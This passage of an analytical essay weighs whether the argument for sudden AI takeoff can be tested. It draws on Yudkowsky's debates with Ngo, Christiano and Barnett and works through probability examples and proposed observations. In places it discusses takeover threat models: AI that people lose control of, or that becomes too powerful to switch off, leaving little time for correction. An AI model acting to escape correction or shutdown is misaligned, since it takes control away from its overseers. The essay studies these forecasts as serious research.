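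Yudkowsky wanted more analysis as well. That September he told Hanson on the Extropians mailing list that a debate needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". He thought Vinge's view was correct but too abstract.

By 2021 he had a reason not to publish such a model himself. In another conversation recorded by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said he had specific ideas about how to build AI of human-level generality other than by making existing networks bigger. He thought that publishing his theory would do the world a disservice if it was true, and that any argument relying on it would be unsound if it was false. Secrecy may be prudent, but outsiders can't test a model they haven't seen, so they have little reason to give it much weight.

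The complaint about inquiry concerns how people use the argument and would not make the argument false. It also describes the 1990s better than the present, because researchers now build detailed models of takeoff. At least one of these models explicitly allows for improvements that nobody has thought of.

### The requests of 2021

Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had made any predictions of what AI would be able to do before it reached human-level generality. Yudkowsky replied "not especially". He added that, on his model of the future, he was not supposed to know this, except in "a rare flash of predictability".

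The answer is consistent with the argument, since someone who expects surprises should not claim to know which path AI will take. But if Yudkowsky's view did not favor any particular path, the path AI took can't be strong evidence for it. Yet in his dispute with Christiano, he wrote of the sort of person who believed Hanson in 2008 and was then "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3. To count these surprises in his favor, he would have to show that they were more likely on his view than on Hanson's.

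Ngo also asked what the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, meant for the 2008 case. Yudkowsky had concentrated on AI that improves itself, but AI had instead become much more capable because companies used far more computing power. He admitted that he had missed this. He still called his original argument "unfalsified" about what happens once people lose control of a sufficiently smart AI, and said that other things had also been true and had happened first.

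Ngo replied that the original argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would come along and make self-improvement less important. Yudkowsky accepted this. Ngo then argued that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident in the importance of self-improvement, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Ngo seems right about any specific route to powerful AI. The argument from unforeseen strategies is different, because it doesn't specify a route and would lead us to expect a surprise. But if its defenders would have counted an expected route as support for self-improvement and also count an unexpected one as support for unforeseen strategies, neither outcome could count against their view.

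To find a test, Ngo asked about an AI that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said this would not count as science if the AI had read its points on the internet. He also would not rule out AI getting papers past scientific reviewers, because he did not trust the reviewers. Ngo said this made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

Yudkowsky and Ngo found one possible disagreement. Yudkowsky suspected that AI trained without much general intelligence would stay below even a very unintelligent person at science, which Ngo called a strong prediction. AI has since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That would count against Yudkowsky's guess only if these systems lack general intelligence, and the two had not agreed on how to tell whether a system has it.

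Christiano also wanted predictions. On the same day in September, according to MIRI (2021), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky responded live to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* and then talked with him. Christiano asked why a civilization of AIs working by themselves would make almost no progress and then suddenly make very rapid progress. Yudkowsky said such questions sounded to him like requests for his earlier predictions about global warming. (Someone who had watched our ancestors make stone tools would have seen almost no effect on the climate, and would have learned little about the effect of power stations.)

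In an online discussion afterwards, Christiano said he wanted predictions on the record so that in five years they would not both say that their own view looked better in hindsight. He offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky liked. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano should have announced in advance that he expected systems like GPT-3. He said that once people know which graph to draw, somebody can always draw a straight line through the past data.

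A fair objection to the believers in smooth progress is that they may always be able to find a smooth trend afterwards. Yudkowsky gave the example of a sudden leap in AI's ability to prove theorems. Christiano might then explain that researchers had moved from a model with 700 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to one with 70 billion, so the leap was to be expected. If such an explanation is always available, the belief in smooth progress is no easier to refute than a prediction of sudden gains whose defenders can always say that the machine was not smart enough.

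Christiano's solution was to compare probabilities. Suppose that Yudkowsky gives each of five "crazy" events a 20 percent chance and Christiano gives each 5 percent. If the events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is:

- Yudkowsky: 0.8⁵ = 0.33
- Christiano: 0.95⁵ = 0.77

If none of the events happened, the evidence would favor Christiano by about 2.4 to 1. If 2 out of 20 happened, it would favor him by only about 1.4 to 1, because 10 percent is between the two men's estimates. The discussion did produce the Olympiad forecasts, and the outcome later favored Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1.

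### Barnett's complaint and the 2025 essay

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who thinks it will probably be very good for people alive today, made a broader complaint in 2024 in response to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan for communicating the danger of AI. He wrote that the institute's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe they expected, which made their theories appear unfalsifiable. He argued that a model of reality that supports sweeping claims with high confidence should also support some new predictions about the years before the catastrophe, so that others can judge whether the model is correct.

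Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, extended the complaint to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They mainly criticize the book's theory of AI motives, which is that current training methods will give AI strange preferences and that a powerful AI acting on them would kill everyone. Much of the essay has no bearing on sudden gains, because an AI could want exactly what its makers want and still find shortcuts they had not foreseen.

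Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about the systems that come before it. They do not demand that anyone produce a dangerous superintelligence as evidence. Their point about earlier systems applies to this argument too. If smarter minds find routes to greater capability that we can't anticipate, we should see some sign of this as AI gets smarter. Someone who expects no sign until AI is far beyond human ability needs to explain why the effect starts so late.

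They also object to theories that only explain events afterwards. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, but said that each new piece of evidence had always been compatible with their theory. The same objection applies when a defender of the argument from unforeseen strategies points to a surprise without having said beforehand how likely it was. This is one reason people who scored the 2008 debate still disagree about who won.

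Third, Barnett and colleagues question the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between the time before AI could overpower us and the time after, since most technologies develop gradually. They expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world. Likewise, if people engineered their children to be smarter over many generations, there would be many chances to notice and correct problems.

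This is a good reason to ask for evidence of sudden gains, but it doesn't show that they won't happen. Each generation of engineered children would take about twenty years to grow up, while AI might pass through the same number of stages in a few months. Barnett and colleagues say that developers should be able to correct problems along the way unless AI goes "instantaneously" from weak to overwhelmingly powerful, but a three-week transition would hardly leave more time to correct anything.

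### Compared with which rival?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose views on AI are a milder version of Yudkowsky's, replied to Barnett that no theory is unfalsifiable on its own. He takes the word to mean that two theories make the same predictions. In that case, both are equally hard to refute, and neither side can use unfalsifiability as a reason to prefer its own theory.

Views about takeoff can be tested early only if they make different predictions about the near future. A similar discussion used the example of a dog in a burning room. If you say the fire will grow and kill the dog, and I say it will soon go out, we can settle the matter in minutes. If I agree that the fire will grow but think the dog will survive, we will expect to see the same things until nearly the end. Likewise, next year's progress could help decide between someone who expects a sudden gain that year and someone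 who expects slow progress. It would not help if the first person instead expected ten smooth years before the sudden gain.

Another commenter, Martin Randall, objected that two theories can differ in how easy they are to refute. His example was the Second Coming of Christ. If it happens tomorrow, everyone who said it never would is refuted, but if it doesn't, believers can go on waiting. The claim that AI will some day make a sudden gain is likewise harder to refute than the claim that it never will.

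Kokotajlo answered that each day without the event is still slight evidence against it. This works if the believer gives a yearly chance of a sudden gain. If that chance is 10 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Ten such years would then favor the person who expects no sudden gain by nearly 3 to 1, and thirty by about 24 to 1. If the believer instead says the chance is close to zero until AI is smart enough, years without a sudden gain before that point are almost no evidence against the belief.

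Kokotajlo is right that we need a rival to test a theory against, but this doesn't excuse anyone from making predictions. Barnett agreed that the label did not fit Kokotajlo, who had made detailed predictions many times.

### Hard to check is not the same as false

If nobody can test the claim that a sudden gain will come, nobody can test the claim that it won't. A rule that hard-to-test claims are false would make both false, but one of them must be true. Some claims are also hard to check only because the evidence isn't available yet. In 1900, for example, nobody could check what was on the far side of the Moon.

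Without tests, people therefore have reason to keep their initial views, which differ. Barnett begins with the long record of technologies that did not cause disasters, so he thinks doubters can wait for evidence. Yudkowsky starts with the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The most useful distinction seems to come from one participant in these discussions, who argued that a claim isn't suspicious just because it is hard to check, but that high confidence in such a claim is suspicious. Yudkowsky's 2008 passage does fairly well by that standard, because he claims only a significant probability of being surprised. A confident forecast of a takeoff within days would do much worse.

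### Predicting the result without the method

Another reply is that the argument was meant to predict the outcome, not the steps in between. Under Vingean uncertainty, we can be confident of a result without knowing how it will come about, as we could be confident that Deep Blue would win without knowing its moves. One of Barnett's critics compared this to the climate, which scientists can project for 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Another critic gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody knows when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

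Both examples also support Barnett, because someone who can predict an outcome can usually predict something about the path to it, even if only an average. Scientists who project the climate of 2100 also project it for 2040 and 2070. The atom's half-life implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, so a physicist can test it long before the hour is up. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where in the sky it will appear next week.

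Another problem with the comparison to chess is that chess has rules that determine who has won, and a game is over in a few hours. Barnett asked what winning means for an AI, whether the AI wants to win, and why we should picture all of humanity on one side of the board and all AI on the other. To test the claim of sudden gains, one would at least have to specify which measure of capability should rise, by how much and by when.

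In December 2008, a commenter who used the name Unknown turned Yudkowsky's broader view into a bet. Unknown sent him $10, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without paying attention to safety and the world did not end. Unknown thought a week would be long enough to tell, since Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI could take over in that time. So his view has a consequence that could turn out false. But the bet is about catastrophe rather than the speed of improvement, and nobody can settle it until a superintelligence exists.

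### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, uses the term "antipredictions" for forecasts that sound bold only because the listener starts from a narrow guess. He tells of an Australian who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. "You won't win" would sound to this man like a confident claim that needs evidence, though it only spreads the probability evenly over millions of combinations of balls. Similarly, "aliens won't have a sense of humor" sounds very specific, but most possible minds may lack one.

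Yudkowsky applies this to the speed of takeoff. He imagines an AI on processors that perform two billion steps a second, and says that if it takes off at all, it will probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ steps (about six days) or more than 10¹⁹ (about 160 years). He reasons that the range between them is a small part of a scale that runs from the Planck time, an extremely short unit used in physics, to the age of the universe.

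The scale covers about 61 factors of ten, and the range from six days to 160 years covers four of them. Spreading the probability evenly gives that range only about 7 percent, but it also gives a 56 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a nanosecond, the time one of these processors needs for two steps. Nobody believes this, and to avoid it we have to use what we know about computers. We should then also use what we know about AI research. Many experiments take hours and training a new model can take months, so a takeoff of months or years is far more likely than the even spread implies.

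The choice of scale matters just as much. If we spread the probability evenly over the days of the next century, the chance of a takeoff in under a week is about 1 in 5,200, though neither this scale nor the other represents pure ignorance.

Yudkowsky called his calculation "pretty naive". A later reader pointed out that "less than a week" is not an antiprediction, and that only "less than a week or more than a century" is. To rule out the slow case, Yudkowsky adds that a faster AI would overtake a slow one. This assumes that some AI will be fast, which is the point in dispute. Another commenter made a similar complaint about his posts in general, saying that when people told him other outcomes were possible, he kept replying that a very fast takeoff was possible, as if that made it inevitable.

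Antipredictions are still useful against narrow forecasts of any kind. A forecast that takeoff will last between one and three years also needs evidence, because it rules out nearly every possible duration, even though it may sound moderate. This is a good reason to use wide ranges, but it doesn't favor sudden gains over slow ones.

### An example with numbers

In an invented example, two forecasters give probabilities for how much faster AI will progress next year than this year. One expects smooth progress and the other expects surprises. An onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right.

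| Speed-up next year | Smooth view | Surprise view | Which view the result favors | Onlooker's new probability for the surprise view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2x | 80% | 30% | Smooth, by 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 2x to 5x | 15% | 30% | Surprise, by 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Over 5x | 5% | 40% | Surprise, by 8 to 1 | 89% |

A speed-up over 5x would move the onlooker further than one under 2x, but it is also less likely. The onlooker expects the three results with probabilities of 55, 22.5 and 22.5 percent, and the average of the new probabilities, weighted in this way, is:

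0.55 × 27% + 0.225 × 67% + 0.225 × 89% = 50%

If a surprise would make someone more confident in a theory, the absence of one must make them less confident. In the discussion with Barnett, another critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this rule to argue that the institute's theory must have been falsifiable. Its researchers had grown more confident over the years, so if they had reasoned correctly, some possible observations would have made them less confident. In this critic's experience, people sympathetic to the institute deny this.

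Without the percentages, neither result would change anyone's mind. The second forecaster could explain a speed-up under 2x by saying that the AI was not smart enough yet, and the first could find a smooth curve that fits a speed-up over 5x. With the percentages, three years in a row under 2x would favor the smooth view by about 19 to 1, if both forecasters kept the same percentages and treated the years as independent.

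Real results may be less clear than this. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3x to 3x, includes results that would favor either forecaster.

A more serious problem is that a very fast year could happen without unforeseeable strategies. A third forecaster expects AI to speed up research only by doing ordinary work faster. She gives 35 percent to a speed-up under 2x, 35 percent to one between 2x and 5x, and 30 percent to one over 5x. A speed-up over 5x would favor the surprise view over the smooth view by 8 to 1, but over hers by only 40 to 30, or about 1.3 to 1. A year that fast would therefore be strong evidence against smooth progress but weak evidence for unforeseeable strategies. To tell the surprise view from hers, we would have to find out what caused the speed-up.

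### Observations that would count

Several observations could do this, if people agreed in advance on how to read them:

| What to observe | Would count for the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's proposals for improving AI, which experts rate before anyone tries them | Many proposals that experts thought hopeless turn out to work | Experts pick out AI's good proposals as reliably as they pick out human ones |
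| Progress compared with a published forecast that includes all known mechanisms | Progress exceeds the forecast by more and more as AI gets smarter | Progress matches the forecast or falls short of it |
| The sizes of the improvements that AI finds | One discovery brings as much progress as several ordinary years | Progress keeps coming from many small improvements |
| AI that reaches a level of ability that defenders of the argument named beforehand | Much faster gains follow within the time they named | Years pass without such gains |

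The experiment with experts is the most direct test of step 2, and researchers could run it now. Suppose experts read 100 of an AI's proposals for improving how models are trained, and give each a 5 percent chance of working. About 5 should work if the experts judge well, so if 25 do, the experts have missed something. Researchers would have to include human proposals, without telling the experts which are which, because the experts may be too pessimistic about new ideas in general. They would also have to repeat the successful runs, since models have already mistaken lucky results for real improvements.

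Comparing progress with a forecast is harder. The forecast has to account for AI speeding up ordinary research, or gains from this known mechanism will be mistaken for surprises. Researchers also need to know how a company achieved its gains, and companies often keep this secret, as Anthropic did.

The last test would require defenders of the argument to commit to a level of ability, such as AI that does better than the best human researchers at every part of AI research. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested checking how strongly one believes a prediction by asking how worried one is about having to write an excuse if it fails. Defenders would need a very good excuse if AI reached the agreed level and five years later was still improving no faster than known mechanisms would suggest. If AI instead made a large jump soon after reaching that level, through a method that experts had rejected, the skeptics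 would need a very good excuse.
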